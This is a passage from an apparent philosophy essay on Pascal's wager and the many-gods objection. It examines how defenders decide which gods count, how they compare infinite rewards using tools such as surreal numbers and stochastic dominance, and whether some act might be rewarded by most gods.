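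The objection also requires the person's credences to be imprecise. If she assigned an exact number to each god, the two numbers would be very unlikely to match, and the wager would favour the god with the higher one. Duncan can reasonably answer that exact numbers are false precision at this scale. But then she doesn't know which god the wager favours, which is different from knowing that it favours neither, and with *H* at stake she has a strong reason to look for better evidence.

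### How far a common incentive helps

The reply that critics have misread the wager's purpose works best against Diderot and Mackie. If the aim is only to show that some religion is a better bet than none, it doesn't matter that an imam can use the argument too, because he and Pascal agree on that point. The reply is weaker if each god sends the other's worshippers to hell, since the religious options then have no expected utilities to compare with atheism's.

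This reply can't answer the ambitious objection on its own. Once the table includes a contrary god, an incentive that many gods share is no longer common to all of them. As long as any positive credence counts as much as any other, one contrary god can offset a thousand that agree. The defender therefore needs Duncan's point about the marbles first.

The modest objection still remains, and it is harder to answer by counting gods than it may seem. Suppose a person's credences are 2 in 100,000 for the Christian god, 2 in 100,000 for the Muslim god and 3 in 100,000 for the contrary god. The first two together are likelier than the third, but if their rewards are exclusive, she can't get both by joining one religion. She has a 2 in 100,000 chance of reward as a Christian and a 3 in 100,000 chance with no religion. She would have the combined 4 in 100,000 chance only if the Christian and Muslim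 gods rewarded the same act.

Duncan considers a god who would make the choice easy by saving all theists, whatever their religion. Such a god is less arbitrary than one who saves only Christians, but there is less evidence for him. Scriptures usually describe a god who favours people who accept those scriptures, and even a successful philosophical proof that God exists would not show whom he saves. Duncan therefore sees no clear reason to think this god more likely than one who prefers sceptics.

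## Step three: deciding which gods count

Duncan's modest objection needs only one contrary god whom nobody can rank below the Christian one. Many defenders of the wager try to block the argument earlier, by denying that such a god belongs in the decision table. Lawrence Pasternack (2012) collects some of the gods that critics have invented. One rewards people who step on every third crack in the pavement, another punishes people for the insects they have killed, and a third admits only those who prefer Chardonnay to all other wines. In conversation, Pasternack and Saka made up a fourth, who requires everyone to wear purple slippers indoors.

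Hardly anyone takes these gods seriously, but a defender of the wager has to justify dismissing them without giving the unbeliever an equally good reason to dismiss the Christian God.

### Zero, or merely very small

Asked about the many-gods objection, the philosopher William Lane Craig says that people can safely ignore very improbable alternatives, such as Odin. This is good advice in ordinary life, but the wager depends on taking small chances of an infinite reward seriously. If a Christian may ignore Odin because he is improbable, an atheist may ignore the Christian God for the same reason, unless the Christian can justify a probability threshold that falls between the two. Saka writes in his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that when the stakes are high enough, it seems irrational to dismiss an option one admits is possible.

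A rival god drops out of the standard calculation only if its credence is exactly zero. Jeff Jordan accepts this in *Pascal's wager revisited* (1998), but he denies that everything logically possible deserves some credence. It is logically possible that a woman called Jones had no parents, but he thinks it would be unreasonable for her to give the idea any credence. He says a person can likewise assign zero probability to an invented theology that has nothing in its favour except being possible.

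Jordan admits that this has a drawback. Someone with zero credence in the slipper god should regard as fair a bet that pays her nothing if he doesn't exist and costs her $1,000 if he does, even though she can't win and might lose. Jordan thinks the risk is acceptable because only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could exploit her. This defense is less reassuring when the question is what an omniscient being might do than when it is about Jones's parents.

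A credence of zero is also hard to revise. Under Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for updating credences given new evidence, a person multiplies her old credence by a number that reflects how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. Zero multiplied by any number is zero, so she could never come to believe in the slipper god, even if purple slippers began to cure diseases. Most people would surely reconsider if that happened, which suggests that their present credence is negligible but still above zero. That isn't small enough for Jordan's purpose.

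Atheists can also assign zero credence to God. Jordan calls a person who does this a "nonsensical atheist", so he needs a reason why zero credence is sensible for the slipper god but not for the God of Christianity, and he appeals to tradition.

### The backing of a tradition

As Pasternack explains, Jordan starts from cases in which a person's credence can reasonably differ from the objective probability. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so its objective probability is 1 or 0. A mathematician without a proof can still reasonably have a credence in between. A tossed coin could land on its edge, but people sensibly treat heads and tails as the only outcomes. In religion, Jordan thinks we may ignore hypotheses that lack "the backing of a living tradition". Many generations have examined the major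 religions, and he treats those people as epistemic peers whose judgement should carry weight with us. Nobody has examined the slipper god like this, so Jordan calls such hypotheses "maximally implausible". He wants to show only that traditional theism is a better bet than atheism, and he leaves the choice between faiths open.

A coin toss is a poor model for deciding which gods count. Ignoring the chance that the coin lands on its edge makes sense when a dollar is at stake, but it would be a serious mistake if that outcome won an infinite prize.

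Pasternack himself objects that our ancestors could often reason as well as we can but knew less, which made them our intellectual peers but not our epistemic peers. He compares Thomas Aquinas with Isaac Newton, who knew about inertia and so had a reason to reject Aquinas's argument from motion to a first mover. People also believed for centuries that the stars were glimmers of heaven and that demons spread disease. Pasternack adds that the first Christians and the first Muslims had no tradition behind them, so by Jordan's standard they should have rejected their own religions. If they had begun with zero credence, no later evidence could have changed their minds.

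Perhaps Pasternack is too hard on tradition. A religion that has survived centuries of criticism has probably lost its most obvious contradictions, and it may have testimony in its favour that an invention lacks. These are reasons to give it more credence than the slipper god, but they don't justify giving the slipper god zero credence.

Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, raises an epistemological and an anthropological objection to Jordan. Invented gods remain possible, because people can invent something that happens to be true, just as someone who makes up a telephone number may hit on a real one. Even if we consider only religions that people have sincerely held for centuries, those religions conflict. In his encyclopedia entry, Saka describes a form of Buddhism without a god, in which people attain nirvana only by clearing their minds, so anyone who fills her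 mind with belief in God will fail. If nirvana is infinitely good, then on this hypothesis, to gain an infinite reward, people must avoid the belief that Pascal recommends. Saka's version of Buddhism is simplified, but Buddhism is older than Christianity, so Jordan can't reject it for lack of a tradition.

Universalism, the doctrine that God saves everyone, also passes the test. Pasternack points out that some early Christian writers, including Origen and Gregory of Nyssa, held versions of it, and that it reappeared among Quakers and Unitarians after the Reformation. If a person gives universalism any credence, unbelief has infinite expected utility too. So Jordan's test can exclude the slipper god and still leave hypotheses that undermine the standard wager in the same way.

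### The simplest god

William Lycan and George Schlesinger borrow their test from science. Infinitely many curves fit any finite set of measurements, and scientists normally prefer the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger think that someone choosing among countless possible gods should also prefer the simplest, which they take to be a perfect being. Calling a god perfect specifies how powerful, wise and good he is, whereas describing one who is very powerful, fairly wise and fond of wine requires a separate assumption for each trait.

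Bradley Armour-Garb, another defender of the wager, argues that these scientific methods don't solve the problem. One reason to agree is that scientists who prefer a simple curve don't give other curves zero credence. They can also take another measurement and change their minds, but nobody can test claims about the afterlife before having to bet. If simplicity raises a person's credence in a perfect being to 1/10 and lowers her credence in the slipper god to one in a trillion, each god still contributes an infinite amount to the standard calculation.

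Simplicity also does not settle whom a perfect being would save. "A perfect being who saves everyone" is at least as simple as "a perfect being who saves Christians", and much simpler than any full statement of Catholic doctrine, which includes three persons in one God, one of whom became a man. A person could therefore accept the preference for simplicity and still have no reason to go to Mass.

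Schlesinger also appeals to the Principle of Sufficient Reason, roughly the claim that everything has an explanation. Saka answers that people who accept a version strong enough to lead to God are probably theists already, and so don't need the wager. People who reject that version have no reason based on it to think theism more probable than atheistic Buddhism, or a god with human characteristics more probable than a remote creator.

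### Using only the wager's own rules

Pasternack objects that while believers may find all these defences persuasive, the wager is for unbelievers, who have no reason to trust religious tradition. He therefore looks for grounds that anyone who wagers must already accept, and proposes four constraints, each excluding a different kind of god.

His first constraint is that a choice must lead to a stable outcome. This excludes tricksters such as the Norse god Loki, who might reward one follower and reject an equally devoted one on a whim. Pasternack marks the unknown results with question marks:

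| | Traditional god exists | Trickster exists | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the traditional god | ∞ | ? | *f* |
| Choose the trickster | −∞ or 0 | ? | *f* |
| Choose neither | −∞ or 0 | ? | *f* |

He concludes that nobody can choose the trickster on decision-theoretic grounds, and emphasises that he hasn't given the trickster zero credence. But the first row also has a question mark, so if the trickster keeps some credence, nobody can calculate the expected utility of choosing the traditional god either. Moreover, unpredictable behaviour doesn't always prevent a calculation. Suppose a person thinks that the trickster would save half of humanity at random and let the rest cease to exist. Each row then has a 1/2 chance of ∞ in the middle column. If the traditional god also merely lets unbelievers cease to exist, all three acts, including choosing neither god, have infinite expected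 utility.

The second constraint is that outcomes must vary with what people choose, and Pasternack uses it against universalism. He calls universalism a wasted bet, because a universalist god would save people who bet on someone else, while an exclusive god might punish people who bet on universalism. This is a good reason not to bet on universalism, but unbelievers still have a chance of salvation, because universalism might be true. Pasternack can still compare the options under each possible god, which favours the traditional believer as long as a religious life is no worse in finite terms than a nonreligious one. He assumes in a note that the two lives have equal finite value, but someone who prefers a nonreligious life can disagree. The defender then needs some way to rank a likelier infinite reward above a less likely one.

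The third constraint rules out gods whom a person can't accept without distrusting her own reasoning. Suppose a powerful deceiver interferes with people's arithmetic and promises heaven to anyone who believes in him. A person who accepted this would have to doubt the calculation that led her to accept it, which Pasternack calls a performative contradiction. He applies the same test to the slipper god, assuming that purple slippers really do matter more than kindness or honesty. Someone who accepted that would have been so wrong about value that she could hardly trust her judgement that heaven is worth having.

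This ingenious argument works only against gods who require belief. A person can wear purple slippers as a precaution without believing that they matter, much as people touch wood. If the god cares only about footwear, the wearer will get the reward without having to distrust her own reasoning.

The slippers might instead be as trivial as they look, and the god unjust. Critics could then invent infinitely many such gods, each demanding a slightly different shade of purple. Pasternack's fourth constraint comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that practical reason commits people to a universe in which happiness ultimately matches moral worth. That commitment rules out a god who damns kind people over the colour of their slippers. Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Arguments in favour of theism* also draws on Kant. It recasts the wager around the idea that those who are "pleasing to God" will be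 rewarded, and it too claims to overcome the many-gods objection.

Pasternack concedes that his version works only if Kant's view, or something like it, is correct. Many unbelievers think the universe is indifferent to justice, yet they seem to have no difficulty reasoning about what to do. The constraint may also rule out some of the gods he wants to keep. He says, plausibly, that rules about food or ritual can have value if following them brings people into a right relationship with a god who deserves worship. But this doesn't explain why such a god would condemn an honest and generous person who sincerely joined the wrong religion. Duncan thinks exclusive salvation is very unlikely for much the same moral reason.

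A contrary god can do better on these tests than the traditional one. Saka describes a "Professor's God", who rewards people for humbly remaining sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who adopt theism out of self-interest. This god's policy is stable and treats different choices differently, he doesn't deceive anyone, and he rewards a trait that many people admire. Pasternack might reply that nobody can sincerely wager on a god who forbids wagering. But a person who learns of this god can stop wagering and remain a sceptic without contradiction.

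Pasternack says that critics must now test the gods they invent against his constraints before adding them to the table. He doesn't claim to have found the one god worth betting on. His demand seems fair, but critics already have a god who can satisfy the constraints.

### One religion at a time

A defender can also start from the person deciding. In *Pascal's wager revisited*, Jordan says that the wager can persuade only people for whom theism is a live hypothesis, one they could adopt without revising a great many other beliefs. He thinks theism is live for many people, but becoming a Druid is not. Jordan counts revision against a hypothesis, so when two have about equal prudential support, he recommends the one that requires less.

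The ease of adopting a belief could help to break a tie, but it can't justify leaving a hypothesis out of the table. Becoming a Druid takes finite effort, and the wager is supposed to show that no finite sacrifice matters when the reward is infinite. Convinced atheists may also find the Professor's God easier to accept than the Christian one, since they could go on living almost exactly as they do now.

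Samuel Lebens, in *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* (2020), agrees that earlier writers failed to justify ignoring religions that seem exotic or unappealing. He argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, when they ignore all religions but one. This leads to several Pascals, including Jewish, Christian and Muslim ones. Diderot thought it embarrassing that an imam could use Pascal's argument, but Lebens can allow that both Pascal and the imam reason well. Their conclusions needn't contradict each other if each is about what is rational for a particular person, just as two doctors with different test results can rationally prescribe different treatments.

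A person can make a bad bet without being to blame for it, however. A walker who hasn't heard that a bridge is down can't be blamed for setting out towards it, but once she hears, she should take the news into account. Likewise, anyone who has heard the many-gods objection should take it into account. Some people might still rightly refuse to consider other religions, much as a loyal friend would refuse to put a price on the friendship. But that kind of loyalty belongs to people who already have a religion. It doesn't justify the same refusal by an unbeliever who has none, or who has seriously considered several.

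Lebens's proposal is therefore best suited to people like Franklin's Parisian, who can take only one religion seriously. Each of them can use a decision table with a single god in it. But the god differs from table to table, so someone outside all these communities can't use the proposal to choose a table.

### What a shorter list can do

Some defenders combine evidence and prudence in two stages, a method that Saka calls run-off decision theory. In one version, a person uses evidence to draw up a short list of religions, then chooses the best bet on the list. But she must drop some possibilities merely because they are unlikely, which is hard to justify when the stakes are infinite. In another version, she first decides on prudential grounds to have some religion, then uses evidence to choose one. The Professor's God undermines the first stage of this version, because if he is possible,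 a person with no religion could also receive an infinite reward.

In 1998 Jordan proposed giving salvation an enormous finite value, as Duncan later did, so that the defender no longer has to give the slipper god zero credence. But with a finite value, the Christian God's improbability counts too. Jordan divides people who think God less likely than not into thirds by credence, and thinks the finite wager could persuade the top third and some of the middle third, but not the bottom third. The finite value also brings back the comparison between the Christian God and the contrary god that Duncan thinks nobody can make.

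In a later essay, *Theistic Belief and Religious Uncertainty*, Jordan keeps a rival god in the table and still tries to defend the wager. This "deviant" deity rewards its own followers and people who believe in nothing supernatural, but not theists. Each numbered *F* in the table is a finite value.

| | God exists | No deity exists | Deviant deity exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | ∞ | F₂ | F₃ |
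| Believe in neither | F₄ | F₅ | ∞ |
| Believe in the deviant deity | F₇ | F₈ | ∞ |

Jordan assumes that F₃, F₄ and F₇ are equal. Each row then has the same best and worst outcomes, so he uses the middle column to decide between the rows. If theists have happier lives even when there is no God, F₂ is the highest value in that column, and theism is the best choice. He calls this a Jamesian wager, after William James, who emphasised the benefits that belief brings in this life.

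This is an improvement on ignoring the rival. But Jordan's rule is for people who have no idea how probable the different possibilities are. Someone who thought the deviant deity a thousand times likelier than God would be foolish to choose theism because it offered a slightly happier life on earth. And if Christians and Muslims are equally happy, the middle column gives no reason to prefer either religion.

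Unbelievers will agree to leave out the slipper god, since they already think he is a joke. They are unlikely to accept a stricter test that leaves out atheistic Buddhism and the Professor's God but keeps Christianity, unless they already find Christianity more credible. Even if they accepted such a test, Judaism, Christianity and Islam all have long traditions, so a defender who wanted to recommend just one would still need evidence about which is true.

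## Step four: comparing infinite rewards

A person who has decided which gods count may still have several in her table. If she can't collect every god's reward, she has to compare one chance of infinite happiness with another. The standard wager gives her no way to do this, and the problem arises even when the table contains only one god.

### Tossing a coin for God

The philosopher Antony Duff pointed out in 1986 that a person can have an infinite expected utility without wagering for God outright. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, developed the objection. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, wagers for God if it lands heads, and wagers against him if it lands tails. This is a mixed strategy, meaning that she lets a chance device decide which act to perform. By the wager's own arithmetic:

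EU(toss the coin) = (1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × a finite number) = ∞

Wagering for God outright also has an expected utility of ∞, so she has no reason to prefer it to flipping the coin. She could equally roll a die and wager for God only on a six, or wager for God only if she wins the lottery.

Hájek argues that she still has a chance if the coin lands tails, so she needn't think again for that reason. She might still come to wager for God later, so whatever she does next also has infinite expected utility.

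The same is true of people who never toss a coin. Someone who goes for a beer instead of thinking about the wager has some chance of ending up religious, and so does someone who practises devil worship. Suppose an atheist thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that she will convert before she dies and a one-in-a-million chance that God exists. Her chance of salvation is then one in a trillion, and a trillionth of ∞ is ∞. The standard table gives wagering against God a finite expected utility only because it leaves out the chance that she will change her mind.

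So ordinary infinite arithmetic can't rank even Pascal's two original options. Hájek concludes that the argument is invalid, because all of its premises could be true and wagering for God would still be only one of many acts with the highest expected utility. One could instead fault Pascal's table for lacking rows for the coin and the die. Hájek prefers to call the argument invalid, because decision theorists normally assume that anyone who can perform two acts can also choose between them at random. He adds that the argument is unsound either way.

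Hardly anyone would conclude that beer is as good a route to heaven as prayer. Jackson and Rogers make the same point about probability as Duncan did with his marbles. They add that an eternity of ecstasy is plainly better than an eternity of moderate happiness, though the standard calculation gives both a value of ∞. They take such cases to show that the arithmetic is at fault, and that a better method of calculation could save the wager.

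Hájek sets two requirements for such a method. Any chance of salvation, however small, must still be worth more than every finite good, and a smaller chance must be worth less than a larger one.

### Choosing the likelier reward

George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties between acts with infinite expected utility by trying to "increase the probability of obtaining the prospective prize". By this rule, wagering for God outright beats tossing a coin to decide, which halves the chance of salvation, and going for a beer, which lowers it much further.

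Schlesinger's rule also applies to rival gods. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) imagine a woman called Theresa whose credence is 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra. Suppose each god gives the same infinite reward to his followers and lets everyone else cease to exist. By the rule, Theresa should worship Odin.

Hájek points out that Pascal never states this rule, so it can't show that his argument was valid, though a modern defender can add it as a premise. The greater difficulty is that the rule depends only on the chance of reward. Suppose that Ra sends outsiders to hell, while Odin still lets them cease to exist. Worshipping Odin then carries a 60% chance of heaven and a 40% chance of hell, while worshipping Ra carries a 40% chance of heaven and no chance of hell. Theresa could sensibly choose Ra, but under Schlesinger's rule she should still choose Odin.

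Hájek shows how to build a similar preference into expected utility itself. He gives each outcome an earthly value and a heavenly value, and compares the heavenly values first. Earthly values matter only if the heavenly ones are equal, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. If salvation has a heavenly value of 1, worshipping Odin has an expected heavenly value of 0.6 and worshipping Ra 0.4, so Odin is the better choice whatever the earthly advantages of worshipping Ra.

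Paul Bartha's relative utilities (2007) measure how far a prospect rises above a baseline outcome without salvation, as a proportion of the rise that salvation would bring. Certain salvation scores 1, a half chance of it scores 1/2, and any finite good scores 0. Theresa's options again score 0.6 and 0.4, so she should choose Odin. According to Chen and Rubio, Bartha's proposal also ranks wagering outright above every mixed strategy.

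In a later essay, Bartha used the replicator dynamics, a set of equations from evolutionary theory in which whatever does better than average becomes more common. In a simple application, Theresa might deliberate by multiplying her credence in each god by the relative utility of worshipping him, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Her credences of 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. Another round gives about 0.84 and 0.16, and after many rounds she is almost certain of Odin. If she had begun with these credences reversed, she would have ended up almost certain of Ra.

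This may be a fair description of how religious practice strengthens belief, as Pascal thought it would, but Theresa has learned nothing new about either god. The only good reason for her final choice is whatever justified her initial preference for Odin. If she had started with a probability of 0.5 for each god, the process would not have changed those probabilities.

### Infinite numbers that can be halved

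Chen and Rubio replace ∞ with surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway invented. They include all the ordinary numbers, and Conway builds each new one by placing it between two sets of earlier numbers. The infinite number ω (omega) comes after 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with nothing above it at that stage. Later stages add numbers such as ω + 1, ω − 1 and ω/2. The system also includes infinitesimals such as 1/ω, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number.

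Unlike ∞, these numbers obey the usual rules of arithmetic. Half of ω is less than ω, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God is worse than simply wagering for him. ω − ω is 0, so a prospect that includes both heaven and hell has a definite value. A prospect with a 90% chance of heaven and a 10% chance of an equally extreme hell is worth 0.9ω − 0.1ω, or 0.8ω.

Theresa now compares 0.6ω for worshipping Odin with 0.4ω for worshipping Ra, so she should worship Odin. The difference of 0.2ω is infinite, so no sum of money from Ra's followers could change her mind. Chen and Rubio regard this as an advantage over giving salvation an enormous finite value, since a large enough payment would then make her switch.

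The main example has three gods. Zeus saves his own followers and damns everyone else. Athena saves everyone. Apollo saves atheists and damns everyone else, including people who worship him.

| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worship Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Worship Athena | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Worship Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

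Suppose a person's credences, from left to right, are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Worshipping Zeus is worth 0.5ω + 0.3ω − 0.1ω + 10, or 0.7ω + 10. Atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10, and worshipping Athena or Apollo is worth −0.3ω + 10, so she should worship Zeus. If her credences are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism is worth the most, at 0.3ω + 50, followed by worshipping Zeus, at 0.1ω + 50.

Chen and Rubio describe the second set of credences as favouring atheism. But the 0.5 credence in there being no god adds the same 50 to every row, and Athena's column also treats every row alike. The choice between worshipping Zeus and being an atheist depends only on Zeus and Apollo:

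EU(worship Zeus) − EU(be an atheist) = 2ω × (credence in Zeus − credence in Apollo)

In the second case, atheism is better because Apollo is more likely to exist than Zeus. This matches Duncan's result for the Christian god and the contrary god.

However, surreal numbers bring back an old problem with the wager. Since some infinite numbers are infinitely larger than others, a critic can invent a god with a bigger heaven. In one version of Chen and Rubio's table, Apollo's heaven is infinitely better than Zeus's. The credences that previously favoured Zeus now make atheism the best choice, even though Zeus is five times likelier. Giving Apollo an infinitesimal credence makes Zeus the best choice again, but it is hard to see what evidence would justify a credence that small.

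Infinitesimal credences are also a problem for the wager when the table has only one god. If salvation is worth ω and a person's credence in God is 1/ω, the product is 1, which is less than the value of a pleasant enough secular life. Hájek thinks Pascal may have anticipated this, because Pascal says the bet is compelling only when there isn't "an infinity of chances of loss".

Hájek's deeper objection is theological. For Pascal, adding one to infinity makes no difference, which fits the idea that salvation is the best thing a person could have. But if salvation is worth ω, a reward worth ω + 1 would be better, and one worth ω² infinitely better. Hájek thinks every repair must either allow for something better than salvation or, it seems, make a 50% chance of salvation worth as much as certain salvation.

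Chen and Rubio answer that a larger number doesn't imply a better reward. A person could give an apple the value ω and salvation ω² without changing any of her preferences, so the numbers only represent how she ranks her options. They also doubt that it is rational to be indifferent between salvation and salvation plus an apple. Their reply seems good for anyone who doesn't need to preserve Pascal's own theology.

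### A better chance of every result

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a rule that avoids expected utilities altogether. Under this rule, an option is rationally permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible result, it gives an equal or higher chance of an outcome at least that good, and for some result the chance is higher. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The $2 ticket dominates the $1 ticket, even though the $1 ticket pays more on heads, because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2.

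The rule can handle infinite rewards because it never multiplies them. In one of Tarsney's examples, a person chooses between a 1% chance and a 10% chance of an infinite reward, and gets 10 if she doesn't receive it. She must take the 10% chance. In another, the first option has a 9% chance of an infinite loss and a 1% chance of an infinite gain, and the second option reverses those chances. Both options give the same finite result in the remaining 90% of cases. The sum of infinities is undefined for both, but the second option clearly dominates the first.

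For Theresa, worshipping Odin dominates worshipping Ra if the two ways of life are equally pleasant. But suppose Odin's rituals are slightly more tiresome, so that her earthly life is worth 9 if she follows him and 10 if she follows Ra. Her chance of getting at least 10 is then 60% with Odin, because she gets it only if she is saved, and 100% with Ra. Neither option now dominates the other, so she may choose either.

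This makes Tarsney's reply to the coin-tossing objection weaker than it looks. He says that his rule answers the objection, but it does so only if religious life requires no sacrifice. If religious life requires giving up ordinary pleasures, a person who tosses the coin has a better chance of keeping them, and the rule permits her to toss it. Tarsney accepts that people may sometimes decline the wager, but a defender who wants to show that they must take it needs a stronger rule.

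Tarsney has a way to strengthen the dominance rule. He argues that people are usually very uncertain about how much value the world contains apart from the results of their own choices. When they add this background uncertainty to each option, small finite differences can stop mattering. He imagines Methuselah, the only being in the universe, choosing between 100 more years of happy life and a 10% chance of 1,500. Neither option dominates the other. But suppose a magic box will then add or subtract a random and possibly enormous number of years. The gamble then gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, so he should take it.

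Tarsney calculates that, with a certain spread of background uncertainty, a 1% chance of an infinite reward dominates any guaranteed benefit up to slightly more than 10 units. By the same method, Theresa should choose Odin as long as following him means giving up no more than about 405 extra units. If she would have to give up more than that, the rule permits either god. These figures depend on how uncertain she is about the rest of the world, which is an odd thing for a choice of religion to depend on, though Tarsney argues that it is less strange than it seems.

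### Peter and his eight worldviews

Jackson and Rogers use a simpler method than surreal numbers. They assume that a finite being can feel only a finite amount of pleasure at any moment, though it may live forever. They calculate the expected utility of each option over longer and longer periods and see what ratio the totals approach. Two endless heavens worth 1 and 100 units a day therefore stand in the ratio 1:100. Bartha also uses ratios, but his compare infinities of different sizes, while Jackson and Rogers use only finite numbers. Their assumption about pleasure also prevents anyone from inventing a god whose heaven is infinitely better than all the others.

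In their example, a fictional man called Peter is choosing between eight worldviews. Each assigns a yearly reward to people who choose it, and all but universalism assign a yearly penalty to people who don't. The descriptions are deliberately crude, and "Plato" stands for a view loosely based on the *Republic*.

| Worldview | Peter's credence | Reward per year | Penalty per year | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
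| Atheism | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 100 years |
| Universalism | 0.20 | 10 | 0 | infinite |
| Plato | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 years |
| Buddhism | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 100 trillion years |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | infinite |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | infinite |
| Islam | 0.03 | 10 | 20 | infinite |
| Christianity | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | infinite |

Over the first year, atheism does best. The chance that it is true contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5 and universalism contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2, while the other six worldviews subtract 1, 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, leaving a total of 3.6. Every other choice has a negative total, mainly because Peter thinks atheism is so likely to be true. After a century, atheism's total is 360 units, and its rewards and penalties stop.

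By 10,000 years, Plato and Buddhism share the lead with 5,500 units each. (Jackson and Rogers's own figures for this stage are about ten times too large, and they put atheism last when it should be universalism, but these slips don't affect the final result.) By 100 trillion years, Buddhism leads on its own with about 160 trillion units. After that only the worldviews with infinite durations add anything, and each choice gains or loses a fixed amount every year. For Islam, the amount is:

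2 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.5

The terms come from universalism, Mormonism, Hinduism, Islam and Christianity, in that order. The same calculation gives 0.6 for each of the first four worldviews in the table, 1.2 each for Mormonism and Hinduism, and 0.9 for Christianity. As the period grows, the earlier finite totals become negligible, and the ratio of the eight expected utilities approaches 2:2:2:2:4:4:5:3. Peter should choose Islam because its expected utility is the largest.

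The ratio makes Islam look two and a half times as good a bet as atheism, but this is misleading. Universalism adds 2 units a year to every row, because its god gives everyone the same heaven. Taking out that contribution changes the totals without changing their order:

| Peter's choice | Yearly total in the long run | Total without universalism |
|---|---|---|
| Islam | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Mormonism or Hinduism | 1.2 | −0.8 |
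| Christianity | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Any of the other four | 0.6 | −1.4 |

The differences between the rows are more informative than the ratios. Choosing Islam is worth 0.9 units a year more than choosing atheism, whatever Peter thinks of universalism. That is his credence in Islam multiplied by the sum of the reward he would gain and the penalty he would avoid, or 0.03 × (10 + 20). The difference is 0.6 each for Mormonism and Hinduism, and 0.3 for Christianity.

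Universalism drops out of the comparison only if its heaven is the same for everyone. Jackson and Rogers mention that heaven might have different levels, worth 10 or 12 units a day. If a universalist god gave the extra 2 units only to people who believed in universalism, Peter would gain 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 by believing in it, which is more than he would gain from Christianity.

Islam comes first because of its penalty. Peter thinks Mormonism and Hinduism are just as likely and equally rewarding, but he has less to fear from rejecting them. If Christian preachers persuaded him that their hell was worth −100 a year instead of −20, without making Christianity seem any less likely, Christianity would be worth 0.01 × (10 + 100) = 1.1 and would overtake Islam. So a religion can become a better bet just by threatening outsiders with a worse punishment. Peter's best defence would be to find the more extreme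 threat less credible.

### Why evidence matters again

With only one god in the table, most of these repairs preserve the wager's appeal. Hájek designed his so that any ordinary positive credence in God would be enough to justify wagering. When the table includes rival gods, the choice depends on how one's credences in them compare. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is not "an end run around the evidence".

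A little evidence could change Peter's best choice. If he read something that raised his credence in Christianity from 1% to 4%, at the expense of atheism, Christianity would be worth 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 and would replace Islam as his best choice, even though he would still think it 96% likely to be false. Jackson and Rogers expect Atheism+ to lose for most people, who will find some other infinite worldview more credible, but it could win for Peter. If he instead moved a tenth of his credence in atheism to Atheism+, with a reward and penalty of 10 each, atheism would gain 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit a year, slightly more than Islam's 0.9.

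Peter also needs evidence about himself. Jackson and Rogers recommend multiplying each religion's value by the probability that an attempt to convert to it will succeed. If he had only a 60% chance of becoming a sincere Muslim but was sure he could become a Mormon, Islam would be worth 0.54 to him and Mormonism 0.6. Chen and Rubio make a similar point about religions that give their best followers an infinitely better heaven. In their example, a person has a credence of 0.6 in Zeus and 0.4 in Athena, who in this version is as exclusive as Zeus. She expects to be a poor follower of Zeus and a good one of Athena. Her chance of the best heaven is therefore 0.1 with Zeus and 0.3 with Athena, so she should worship Athena even though she thinks Zeus is more likely to exist.

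All this is a problem for anyone who hoped the wager would let them avoid comparing religions. It is less of a problem for a defender like Franklin, who already thinks a modern reader should investigate them. But the repairs work only if people have credences precise enough to compare, and Duncan doubts that anyone has them for gods who are all very unlikely. If Peter could say only that Christianity and Islam each had a probability between 1% and 5%, each would be worth between 0.3 and 1.5 units a year to him, and he couldn't tell which was the better bet.

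## Step five: looking for an act that most gods would reward

Peter can't tell whether Christianity or Islam is the better bet if all he knows is that each has a probability between 1% and 5%. If he could do something that both the Christian and the Muslim god would reward, he wouldn't need to know. Defenders who say that the question "which God?" misses the point of the wager need such an act, but they rarely say what it is.

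### Versions of the reply

In *Common objections to Pascal’s wager*, Askell imagines a person at the gates of heaven choosing between two doors. Door A leads straight in. Door B gives her one chance in a billion of getting in, and otherwise she ceases to exist. Askell thinks that anyone with even a slight preference for door A should reject the many-gods objection.

Like Duncan's marbles, the doors show that one infinite bet can be better than another, but not which religion, if any, corresponds to door A. Jackson concludes from a similar case that people should wager for the religion they think most likely. To follow that advice, they still have to answer "which God?" by comparing the evidence.

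A casino is a closer parallel to a shared incentive. Suppose a player at one table wins a lottery ticket by picking 1 and gets nothing by picking 0. Other people are winning and losing tickets at other tables, but that gives her no reason to pick 0, because picking 1 doesn't affect her chances at those tables and she can play there later. Some defenders think that other gods matter just as little to a bet on the Christian God. But a god with an exclusive reward is like a table that turns away anyone who has played elsewhere, and if there are tables like that, she has to care which one she sits at.

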